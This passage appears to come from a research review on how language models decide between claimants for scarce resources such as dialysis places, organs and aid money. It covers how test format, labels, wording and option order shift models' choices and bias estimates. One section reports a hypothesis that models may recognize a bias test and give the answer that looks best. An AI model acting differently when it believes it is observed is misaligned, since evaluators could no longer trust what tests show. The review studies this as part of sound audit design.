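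### Why the two kidney studies disagree

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients. In the earlier study, patients differed in age, drinking or dependents, which gave the models a reason to prefer one of them. In the later study, the prompt described the patients as identical in all relevant aspects except past behavior. According to the prompt, Patient B had stopped that behavior, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as Patient A.

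This simple explanation can't be complete, because three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study also differed only in drinking. In those pairs, models generally favored the lighter drinker when they had to choose, and they rarely flipped a coin when they could. But the earlier study's prompt didn't say that both patients had the same prospects, so a model could have treated drinking as a sign that the transplant was less likely to succeed. When the researchers removed the chat history, three models did begin to flip coins consistently in one or two of these pairs.

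The later study's hip replacement version, in which smoking affected recovery, partly tests the patient-based explanation. Claude Haiku switched to the non-smoker, which fits that explanation, but most other models kept choosing the lottery. This suggests that something else is involved, although the smoker in this version had also quit, which may have made the surgical risk seem small.

The two studies' results may differ because they tested different models. The earlier study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and others of their time, while the later one used mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers may have trained newer models to avoid judging patients by their behavior. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and it was also the most sensitive to the label of the third option, so its results can't yet show whether the choice of models explains the difference.

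Labels explain little on average, since models chose "Flip a coin" only six points less often than "Decide randomly". The surrounding questions may matter more. Removing the chat history made lotteries slightly more common in the earlier study and less common in the later one. Perhaps a series of easy choices between different patients encourages a model to keep choosing, while a series of questions about blame and fairness encourages it to keep randomizing.

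One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use a pair of patients from the earlier study, two 32-year-olds without dependents, one of whom had two drinks a day and the other none. Half of the prompts would add that both patients have the same prospects after a transplant, and half, chosen independently, would add the questions about responsibility and fairness. The third option would have the same label in every prompt, but its position would vary, because the earlier study listed it between the patients and the later one listed it last. Llama 3.3 70B, other open models from the earlier study and current models would answer every version.

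| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Lotteries become common in old and new models once the patients have equal prospects | The patients |
| New models choose lotteries in every version, and old models in none | The model generation |
| Lotteries become common only alongside the questions about blame and fairness | The surrounding questions |

Equal prospects probably matter for some models, but the hip results and the drop from 83 to 64 percent suggest that the model generation and the surrounding questions matter too.

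### Matching the test to the system

The test format should depend on what the deployed system is allowed to do. A test that offers a lottery is poor evidence of how software will behave when it must return one name, as is a forced-choice test for a system that can send close cases to a nurse.

| The deployed system may | The test should offer | The tester should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only name a claimant | The two claimants | Choice probabilities in both orders |
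| Declare a tie | The claimants and "equal claims" | Whether ties end as one claim gets stronger, and who benefits from the tie-break |
| Hold a lottery | The claimants and "equal-chance lottery" | Whether lotteries become rarer as one claim gets stronger |
| Refer the case to a person | The claimants and "refer to a human" | Whether referrals are more common for some groups |

If the system may respond in more than one of these ways, such as by declaring a tie, holding a lottery or refusing, the test should list each as a separate option. With a single "neither" option, the tester couldn't tell whether a model was trying to be fair or avoiding the choice. Even if the system can only name a claimant, a second run with a tie option is useful. A priority that disappears in that run, as GPT-4o's ranking of countries did, still affects who gets the resource, but the tester should describe it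 as a tendency under forced choice rather than a value. If nobody knows how the model will be used, the tester should run the same cases in both formats and report both results.

Ordinary software should run any lottery. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models' choices were far from evenly split even when the instructions called for random answers or the models' output described the choices as random. A model can recommend a lottery, but if it also picks the winner, the bias that the lottery was meant to remove may decide the outcome.

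Referral also delays decisions, which a count of final decisions would not show. If a model refers 30 percent of cases involving older patients and 10 percent of the others, older patients will wait longer on average for an answer, even if the model never ranks them lower.

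## Rating, ranking, splitting and pricing the same claimants

Allowing ties or lotteries changes the answers a model can give about two claimants. Many real systems ask a different kind of question altogether:

| Format | What the model returns | Decision it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | A score for one claimant | Scoring loan files as they arrive |
| Ranking | An order for several claimants | Ordering a waiting list |
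| Splitting | A share of a fixed total for each claimant | Dividing an aid budget |
| Pricing | An amount for one claimant | Setting a loan limit, a grant or a salary |

A model with stable priorities should give consistent answers when it rates, ranks, splits money among and prices the same claimants. A dialysis patient with a higher rating than another shouldn't rank below them, and the aid applicant who ranks first shouldn't get the smallest share. But the formats differ in the information and constraints they give the model. A model rating a single file has nothing to compare it with, while a model ranking claimants sees all of them and may not be allowed ties. When the model splits a budget, each dollar for one claimant leaves a dollar less for the others, which isn't true when it prices each claimant separately.

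### How much a score can express

A model can give different answers in different formats without contradicting itself. If it rates both dialysis patients 4 out of 5 and then ranks Patient B first, the two answers are consistent, because the rating scale was too coarse to show a small difference. The model does contradict itself if it rates Patient A 4 and Patient B 3 but still ranks Patient B first.

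Ties like this are common. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same 15,406 answers to user questions in several formats, so the models were judging texts rather than claimants. Two or more answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78 percent of the questions when the models could only accept or reject, 60 to 66 percent on a five-point scale, and 40 to 47 percent on a scale from 0 to 100. The 0 to 100 scale separated the answers only about as well as 7 to 12 equally common scores would, because most scores were multiples of five. These figures are for models that always give their most likely score, and averaging several sampled scores for each answer would produce finer distinctions.

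*TrustJudge* (2025) reports ties and also contradictions, in which the lower-scored of two texts wins a direct comparison. It attributes them mainly to coarse five-point scales. Rounding can't fully explain the contradictions, because it can turn a small difference into a tie but can't put the worse text ahead. A reversal requires random variation or a change in how the model weighs the facts. Random variation is certainly part of the cause. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's average scores for two sets of texts differed by only 0.19 points out of ten. When it had to pick the better text of each pair, the winner changed from run to run on many questions.

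The same model can also apply different standards when scoring claimants and when accepting or rejecting them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave a resume an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three useful extras, but MiniMax shortlisted every version every time. The researchers also found the score cutoff that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no decisions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a cutoff of 56 reproduced them with 98.7 percent accuracy, averaged over accepted and rejected resumes. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best cutoff reached only 78.4 percent, possibly because the researchers used one cutoff for all 14 jobs while DeepSeek applied different standards to different jobs.

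Comparing resumes side by side introduced an order effect, which can't occur when each resume is scored alone. All four models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time.

Ratings can also change when the model sees the alternatives. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models gave emotional ratings to gains and losses. The ratings changed steeply for small amounts and then flattened out when each outcome had its own prompt, but were almost proportional to the amounts when all the outcomes were in one prompt. This resembles Hsee's finding that people struggle to judge a number on its own. A model might therefore give nearly the same score to patients with a 70 and an 80 percent chance of success when it rates them separately, but clearly different scores when it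 sees both.

### FairFund-Bench: three tasks for the same aid requests

Audits of race and gender bias in language models had contradicted one another, sometimes about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether differences in the audits' formats could explain the contradictions. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical, rent or education costs, modeled on patterns in 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns. He paired each appeal with names signaling every combination of four racial groups and two genders, which produced 600 requests. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in the same sets.

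Lukk built these groups in two ways. In a transparent audit, the claimants visibly differ only in the tested trait. For example, four requests for rent tell the same story under the names Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In a disguised audit, the claimants also differ in other ways, so no single prompt looks like a test of that trait. Each name comes with a different story, and the names, stories and positions rotate so that every racial group gets each story and each position equally often. A researcher can then estimate the effect of race from the full set of prompts.

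Ratings and rankings gave different pictures of racial bias:

| Compared with White claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black claimants | 0.09 higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic claimants | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower, possibly chance |
| Asian claimants | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

These effects are small. An advantage of 0.09 points is equivalent to gaining one extra point in about one of every 11 ratings, and a loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in about one of every 15 rankings.

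Lukk concludes that the format changes the direction of bias. The results show this only for Asian claimants, and both of their confidence intervals come close to zero (0.005 to 0.09 points in the ratings and 0.017 to 0.116 positions in the rankings). Black claimants lost their advantage when ranked but did not clearly fall behind. The models also always rated requests alone and ranked them together, so the effect of the ranking task can't be separated from the effect of seeing other claimants. Having the models rate four requests in one prompt would help separate the two.

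How the models split the money depended heavily on how obvious the test was. In transparent groups that differed by race or gender, the median model gave every claimant the same amount every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the groups that varied race. In disguised groups, the median rate of equal splitting fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and that between men and women rose from $25 to $102. An equal share for four people is $2,500, so a $121 gap is about 5 percent of a share.

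Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of the models' gaps, so chance differences raise the average. A model that gives everyone $2,500 can't produce a gap by chance, but one whose amounts vary with the story can. If the amounts still varied by $500 (one standard deviation) after allowing for the story, a model that ignored race would show an average gap of about $50 between two racial groups over the 120 disguised groups. Disguised groups with made-up racial categories would measure this noise directly, but FairFund-Bench has none. The $121 is therefore good evidence that transparent audits hide variation, but weaker evidence about how much of it is due to race.

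### Blame matters more than race

Each story in FairFund-Bench also came in five versions, which differed in the cause they gave, if any, for the claimant's need. In one story, the claimant can't pay the rent after losing the use of a car. In one version, the car was damaged in an accident. In another, it broke down because the claimant put off repairs. In a third, the claimant crashed it while driving drunk, and a fourth adds that the claimant has since started counseling. The last version gives no cause.

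When five claimants differed only in what had caused their problem and whether they had taken steps to change, the models gave those with an outside cause $469 more on average than those whose own choices were the cause. Claimants whose own choices were the cause received $691 more than those with a stigmatized cause such as drinking. Among claimants with the same stigmatized cause, those who had taken steps to change received $795 more than those who hadn't. Grok 4.20 raised that last average by giving them $3,508 more, while the other 13 models averaged about $586. These differences are large, since an equal share was $2,000.

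In the rankings, each of the three differences exceeded one place out of five. The differences ran in the same direction for every model in all three tasks, apart from a negligible difference in Mistral Large's ratings. This is much stronger evidence of a stable priority than any of the results on race. The size of the differences was less stable. When Lukk told the models to consider who was "most deserving of support", the median gap between need with outside causes and self-caused need in disguised groups rose from $165 to $381.

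Hosseini and colleagues found that most models would rather hold a lottery than let past drinking or smoking decide who gets an organ. In FairFund-Bench, models could similarly avoid judging the claimants by splitting the money equally, but the median model did so in only 3 percent of the transparent groups that varied the cause. One possible reason is that the organ patients were described in the prompt as having already quit and having equal prospects. Only half of the aid claimants with a stigmatized cause said they were taking steps to change, so a model could expect the money to help the other half less.

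### Why models split the money equally

Lukk offers three explanations for equal splitting in transparent groups. Models may realize that someone is testing them and give the answer that looks best. They may react to the prompt's resemblance to bias tests in their training data without inferring its purpose. Or they may recognize that identical claims deserve identical amounts.

In support of the first two, Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, since models rarely split equally when only the cause of the need varied. But unlike a name, the cause of a need can suggest blame, which gives a model a possible reason to treat claimants differently. A better comparison would vary another irrelevant detail. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) made this comparison using rankings that allowed ties. Five models ranked otherwise identical applications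 and declared a tie every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighborhood.

Ties therefore don't depend on race, which makes the third explanation more plausible. It still isn't clearly right, because the hobby groups also looked like tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models the prompts and asked about their purpose, the models described 89 percent of the hobby groups as tests of fairness or bias, the same share as for the race groups. To tell the explanations apart, a tester could give an innocent reason for the identical text, such as a standard form that every applicant signs, and check whether the models still treat everyone equally.

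Language models do not have a general preference for equal shares. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found that several models told to be fair tended to put total welfare ahead of an equal distribution.

Some models gave identical requests tied ranks, although FairFund-Bench did not allow ties. Ties appeared in 6.8 percent of transparent race groups, compared with 0.06 percent of disguised ones. Lukk left these answers out of the main analysis. Including them as ties barely changed the penalty for Asian claimants, which fell from 0.067 to 0.065 positions.

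A disguised audit is useful only if the models don't recognize it. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70 percent of the disguised groups, but also for 74 percent of placebo groups, whose applicants were all of the same race. When the models answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2 percent of the disguised groups and 5 percent of the placebo groups. The list had probably suggested the answer, so the disguise seems to work.

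### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to find out whether the reversal in FairFund-Bench also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications one at a time, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. Names were the only sign of race and gender.

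The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three domains and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

They also ran equivalence tests for hiring, with limits taken from the published results of FairFund-Bench:

| Black compared with White job applicants | Estimated advantage | Largest effect compatible with the data | Limit from FairFund-Bench |
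| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.084 points | 0.090 points |
| Ranking | 0.008 positions | 0.052 positions | 0.067 positions |

Black applicants may have a small advantage in ratings, about half the published size. In rankings, the data rule out a penalty as large as the published one. The researchers disclose that they added 600 of the groups in the ranking result after seeing the first estimate.

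The ranking test compares Black and White applicants, but the published penalty of 0.067 positions was for Asian claimants, and Lukk had found no clear ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test therefore rules out a penalty of that size for Black job applicants but does not show whether Asian applicants face one.

The results for lending and triage rankings are also inconclusive. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions.

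The study did not test forced orderings either, because its rankings allowed ties. Forcing models to separate equal claimants probably isn't the main cause of the original reversal, though Vohra and Ravikiran suggest it may explain part of it. They recalculated the penalty for Asian claimants in FairFund-Bench as 0.075 positions in disguised groups and 0.050 in transparent ones. In their study, models tied claimants in the transparent groups but not in the disguised ones, so allowing ties should matter less in the disguised groups, where the original penalty was larger.

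The aid requests may be part of the explanation. When the five models rated and ranked the original requests from FairFund-Bench, Black claimants gained 0.193 points in the ratings and Asian claimants lost 0.064 positions in the rankings. Both effects are in the same direction as the published results, but neither is distinguishable from zero.

The order of the applications had a clearer effect. In disguised groups, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standardized units, that is about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though there isn't enough data to confirm that it is larger. The models that Roy and colleagues tested favored whichever resume came later, so a tester correcting for order can't assume that being listed first always helps.

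### Choosing one kidney patient or ranking fifteen

If a model sees all the claimants in both formats, the presence of other claimants can't explain a difference between the results. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim et al., 2025) used this design with real records from the US transplant waiting list. For each of 20 donor kidneys, three models either chose one of 15 candidates or ranked all 15. The researchers ran each task 15 times per kidney, in three different orders.

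They scored the rankings with a method from voting theory called the Borda count. The first of 15 candidates gets 14 points, the second gets 13, and the last gets none, so the average is 7. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with all the medical information included, were:

| Candidates | Average points when ranked | Times chosen | Expected if chosen in proportion to numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
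| White | 6.30 | 121 | 123 |
| Black | 7.47 | 114 | 90 |
| Hispanic | 8.07 | 44 | 60 |
| Asian | 5.96 | 21 | 25 |

Claude ranked Hispanic candidates highest on average but chose them less often than expected given their share of the candidates. Auditors would therefore conclude that Claude favors or disfavors them depending on whether they used only rankings or only choices.

A single ranking can produce both results, because an average covers every position and a choice depends only on the top one. When the researchers left out blood type, height and weight, the only American Indian candidate averaged 11.9 points in Claude's rankings, with almost no variation. That average is high, but it means the candidate placed roughly third every time, and Claude never chose this candidate to receive the kidney.

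The shortfall for Hispanic candidates could also come from a single kidney. Each kidney accounts for 15 of the 300 choices, so one that always went to someone else could explain nearly all of the missing 16. Checking, for each kidney, whether a model chooses the candidate it ranks first would be more informative. If it does, the two formats give the same result, and the difference is only in how the results are summarized.

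### Choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one

Language models also show the preference reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 considered 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. In separate requests, each model said which gamble it preferred and what price it would sell each one for, answering every question ten times.

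Let p be the share of choices that favor the safer gamble, and q the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher. One choice and one pair of prices will then disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The first term is the classic reversal, where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher. The second is the opposite. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.35, the classic reversal occurs 52 percent of the time and the opposite 7 percent. The averages across the four models, in the main version of the experiment, were:

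| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |

Some of this disagreement is random, since a model that answered by coin flip would disagree with itself half the time. Subtracting the second row from the first removes the random part, because the difference between the two terms is p − q. At the lowest reasoning setting, the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest setting, the gap was still 20 points. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better, so they could compare gambles well enough when probability and prize didn't conflict.

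The results fit both scale compatibility and imitation of the human experiments. The test omitted the choices between gambles and cash that Tversky and colleagues used to distinguish wrong prices from circular choices.

The travel and housing study by Ford and colleagues found fewer reversals but many disagreements about size. Depending on the model, the estimates from separate prices and from direct comparisons clearly differed in 42 to 88 percent of the 48 cases, but clearly favored opposite offers in only 2 to 12.5 percent. The lower reversal rate doesn't show that models are more consistent about hotels than about gambles, because Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only if both averages were statistically clear, while the gamble experiment counted every disagreement between individual answers.

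The size of the disagreements also varied between products. When the researchers fitted the single set of dollar values that best matched all of a model's answers, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 percent for hotels. They caution that the hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors may not mean that hotels are harder to value.

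Both studies concern gambles and purchases, not claimants. They are a good reason to test whether a model that prefers one loan applicant would also lend that applicant more, but the result can't be predicted from them. The closest evidence from models judging people is a 2024 study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues, which Lukk discusses. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but assigned women lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting pay for one candidate at a time. As in FairFund-Bench, both the task and the presence of other candidates changed, so either could explain the difference.

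### How to test a change of format

To test whether format changes a model's priorities, researchers should give the same model the same cases in at least two formats, then compare the direction and size of each effect.

Keeping the cases the same takes care even within one study. In a side experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, the schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, so one version of the rating question seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

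Direction, meaning which claimant each format favors, is the easier comparison. For each pair of claimants, the tester can record whether the two formats favor the same person, whether they favor different people, or whether one produces a tie and the other a preference. Only favoring different people counts as a reversal. Repeating each format separately shows how many reversals to expect by chance.

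Size is harder to compare because each format has its own units. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on hiring, and an unbiased result looks different in each format. When a model compares a resume containing irrelevant personal details with a neutral version, it should pick each half the time. When it scores all 41 versions of a resume separately, they should all tie for the top score. Some models had only small score gaps between groups but were still far from that tie, so small shifts could decide who made the shortlist.

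Exchange rates avoid the problem of units. Suppose a model judges the same dialysis patients in three formats, and a tester fits the weight of each fact in each format:

| Format | One more year of age | One more point of success | Points of success that offset one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | −0.012 rating points | +0.020 rating points | 0.6 |
| Ranking | −0.06 (logit weight) | +0.10 (logit weight) | 0.6 |
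| Splitting a budget | −$30 | +$20 | 1.5 |

Every format favors younger patients and patients with better odds. The rating and the ranking also give the same size of trade-off, but in the split, each year of age counts 2.5 times as much. A test that checked only the direction of the preferences would miss this difference.

The same conversion works for traits that shouldn't matter. If a patient's name lowers their share of the split by $40, that is equivalent to two points of success, and the tester can compare those two points with the corresponding figure from the ratings. Lukk used standard deviations instead, which depend on how much the other facts vary. They are also useless when a model gives everyone the same amount, so the overall bias score in FairFund-Bench had to leave out the transparent splits for race and gender.

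A single consistency score can also hide a reversal. FairFund-Bench gives its models 0.74 to 0.88 out of 1 for consistency across tasks, even though the effect for Asian claimants changed direction. The score subtracts the range of each standardized effect, so a change from +0.04 to −0.04 lowers it by only 0.08. Studies should therefore report the direction and size of effects separately.

The design should also separate the effect of the task from the effect of seeing other claimants. A tester could have the model rate each claimant alone, rate them together and rank them together. A change between the two sets of ratings comes from seeing other claimants, and a change between rating and ranking them together comes from the ranking task. In both group versions, the tester should rotate the order of the claimants and include placebo groups. The tester should also run rankings with and without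 ties allowed, since Vohra and Ravikiran tested only rankings that allowed them.

If the formats disagree, an average of their results would describe a system nobody uses. The report should give each format's result next to the decision it resembles, so that a hospital with a waiting list can look at the rankings and a charity with a budget at the splits.

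## Rewording the case

Changing the format alters what the model has to produce. Rewording keeps the format and changes only how the prompt describes the claimants or the decision. Four kinds of rewording need separate tests, because each can shift a choice for a different reason:

| Rewording | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain or loss | "Patient B has an 80 percent chance of doing well." | "Patient B has a 20 percent chance of doing badly." |
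| Action, omission or negation | "The place should go to Patient B." | "The place should not go to Patient B." |
| Neutral or loaded label | "Patient A is an undocumented immigrant." | "Patient A is an illegal alien." |
| The claimant's writing style | "I have been waiting for nine months, and I still drive myself to the clinic." | "Been waiting nine months now. Still drive myself to the clinic." |

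The negated sentence requires the opposite answer, but the same patient should get the place in every row. This is disputed only for gains and losses.

### Chances of success and risks of failure

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, so their attitude to risk can decide the answer. In the dialysis case both outcomes are uncertain, so attitude to risk matters less than how the model compares the probabilities. Patient B's 80 percent chance of success is a third higher than Patient A's 60 percent, but Patient A's 40 percent chance of failure is double Patient B's 20 percent. A model that compares ratios would therefore favor Patient B more strongly when the prompt gives the chances of failure.

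Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported human-like framing effects in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023, but that model is now many generations old. For their study of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gu and colleagues wrote a gain-and-loss pair in which a doctor chooses between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble. One version describes the certain outcome as 100 people saved, and the other as 200 people dying. They report no separate result for this pair, and one would be hard to interpret because the reader has to infer from the description of the gamble that 300 people are at risk.

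Their other examples show how much the surrounding context can change a model's answer. In one, an employee who contributes 5 percent less than others insists on equal bonuses for everyone. GPT-4.1 said he wanted to maximize his pay when the employee was a colleague, but said that performance is hard to measure when the employee was "you". In another, GPT-4.1 chose a more attractive partner for Peter and a higher-earning one for Kate, but its explanation for Kate's choice never mentioned gender. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to find out which words changed its answer.

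In 2024, Nathalie Kirch, Konstantin Hebenstreit and Matthias Samwald published the TRIAGE benchmark, an early test of how wording affects models' triage decisions. Models sorted victims of mass-casualty incidents by urgency, in cases that medical professionals had designed to have a correct answer. The models of the time did best with neutral, factual wording. Adversarial prompts lowered their accuracy, but it stayed above random guessing.

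The closest evidence for newer models comes from Chandak and colleagues, who reworded clinical dilemmas and found that three leading models changed their answers at most about six percentage points more often than when the same wording was repeated. These results aren't directly comparable with TRIAGE's, because TRIAGE measures errors and the clinical dilemmas have no agreed answer.

### Doing nothing and saying no

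Suppose the clinic has provisionally given the dialysis place to Patient A and is considering moving it to Patient B. A model that leaves the place with Patient A may think Patient A has the better claim. It may also have an omission bias, which is a tendency to favor inaction over action, or simply a habit of answering "no". Four questions can separate these explanations:

| Who holds the place | Question | Always prefers B | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
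| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | Should the clinic move it to Patient B? | B | A | A |
| Patient A | Should the clinic leave it with Patient A? | B | A | B |
| Patient B | Should the clinic move it to Patient A? | B | B | B |
| Patient B | Should the clinic leave it with Patient B? | B | B | A |

The last three columns show which patient gets the place. A model that always chooses inaction and one that always answers "no" both give it to Patient B half the time, so neither pattern is visible in the average, and neither is a position lock.

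In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people, as Dolan (2025) recounts in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. In a follow-up with 474 people, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" even when this reversed their recommendation, while people's answers were fairly stable.

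Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate. To look for a cause, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the model before that training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama, though other developers train their models differently.

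There is no good reason to give the place to a different patient just because the question called for "no" instead of "yes". But a clinic that has already promised the place to Patient A has some reason to keep its promise. A tester who wants to measure omission bias should therefore state that the provisional assignment was random and that nobody has told the patients about it.

### "Should" and "should not"

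Elkins and Chun (2026) tested negation directly in a larger study, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas, including one about a repairman who can't afford a daughter's surgery and knows a store that would be easy to rob. The models agreed or disagreed with a proposal in four forms: that the repairman should rob the store, should not rob it, should save the daughter even if that requires robbery, or should not save her if that requires robbery. Agreeing with a "should" proposal and disagreeing with a "should not" proposal both counted as support for the robbery. With 30 answers to each form, the gap between the forms with the most and least support averaged 52 percentage points. It was 81 points for small open models and 36 for commercial models from both the United States and China.

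These gaps overstate the effect of negation. Someone can reject the last proposal because it abandons the daughter, yet the scoring counts this as support for robbery. In a corrected analysis of 16 models, Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, accept that the two longer forms change more than the negation. The simple pair is a cleaner test. If a model's view of the act is fixed and it either supports or opposes it, its rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" add up to 100 percent. Converted from their support scores, the rates were:

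| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals in either form. Elkins and Chun attribute this to blindness to negation, meaning that the models respond to the act and ignore the "not". A habit of disagreeing, which Cheung and colleagues found, would produce the same figures. An easy case could distinguish the two explanations. If two dialysis patients differ only in their chance of success, 90 percent for one and 10 percent for the other, a model that ignores "not" will agree both that the first patient should get the place and that the first patient should not. A model with a habit of disagreeing will reject both statements.

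Neither explanation covers every dilemma. When asked about firing on a building that sheltered probable terrorists and probable civilians, the small models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not. These answers are perfectly consistent by the paper's own scoring, although the paper presents them as another failure to process the negation. In the medical dilemmas, commercial models erred in the opposite direction from the small models, agreeing with "should" 41 percent of the time and with "should not" 93 percent. Correcting for a general habit of saying "no" would have made those answers worse.

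The single-word answers also overstate the models' support for the act. Two people read 198 responses in full, most of them to negated proposals. Of the 102 that the scoring counted as support for the act, 39 did not support it, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed it. One cause may be that the required format put the decision before the reasoning. When Grok 4.1's built-in reasoning was turned on, its gap across the four forms fell from 47 to 20 points. GPT-4o mini could not replace the human readers because it never classified a response as a refusal or as undecided.

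Rejecting both "should" and "should not" can also be reasonable. A model that recommends a coin flip between two dialysis patients can consistently reject both "the place should go to Patient B" and "the place should not go to Patient B." In the human-coded sample, only one response treated the act as permissible but not required, so this position doesn't explain the results above. It could easily matter when patients have similar claims. A tester can allow for this by adding "either patient would be acceptable" as an answer.

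### Two names for the same people

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025), a blog post from October 2025, applied a method similar to that of *Utility Engineering* to newer models. Its lists of groups included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants above every other group on the immigration list, and more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans. It ranked illegal aliens second from the bottom, so its valuations under the two names differed by a factor of more than 40.

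GPT-5's choices implied that one "illegal alien" was worth about three immigration enforcement agents and one immigrant of any other kind about 33, so the change of name changed the implied value by a factor of about 11.

Using two names for the same group tests the effect of wording because the correct exchange rate is known to be exactly 1. If a model values survivors in two countries differently, the difference might reflect assumptions about the countries. When both names refer to the same people, any departure from 1 comes from the words.

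In the same post, GPT-5 valued white lives at about a twentieth of other lives. Renaming a group without changing who is in it can move GPT-5's rates by a factor of 11, so a factor of 20 between two groups is weak evidence of how it values the people in them. The gap could largely reflect how the training data use the words. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several names for each group.

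The names aren't perfect synonyms. "Illegal alien" may call to mind people with criminal records, and either term hints at the politics of whoever wrote the prompt. A tester can reduce the first problem by adding the same definition to both versions, such as "a person living in the country without legal permission". If the gap disappears, the model was probably inferring facts from the name, but if it remains, the model is responding to the word. The tester should compare each name with the same third group in a separate conversation, since a model that sees both names together may recognize the test. A loaded label also shouldn't add a new fact. For example, a description that blames patients for their illness changes the case, as the causes of need did in *FairFund-Bench*.

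The labels of the options need to stay fixed as well. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". If a tester changes both the name of a group and the label of its option, either change could explain the result.

### One complaint in 36 styles

Claimants often describe their own situation, and their vocabulary, grammar and politeness vary with age and education. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether such differences affect who gets money. The test used complaints about banks and lenders from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Priest had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined two age groups, three kinds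 of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

Three systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a correction without payment, or money. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each judged the versions they had written, and JEV, which returns a probability for each outcome, judged both sets. To compare JEV with the other two, Priest set its threshold so that it awarded money as often as they did. The main results come from 1,000 complaints that Priest had set aside and analyzed once, after registering the hypotheses.

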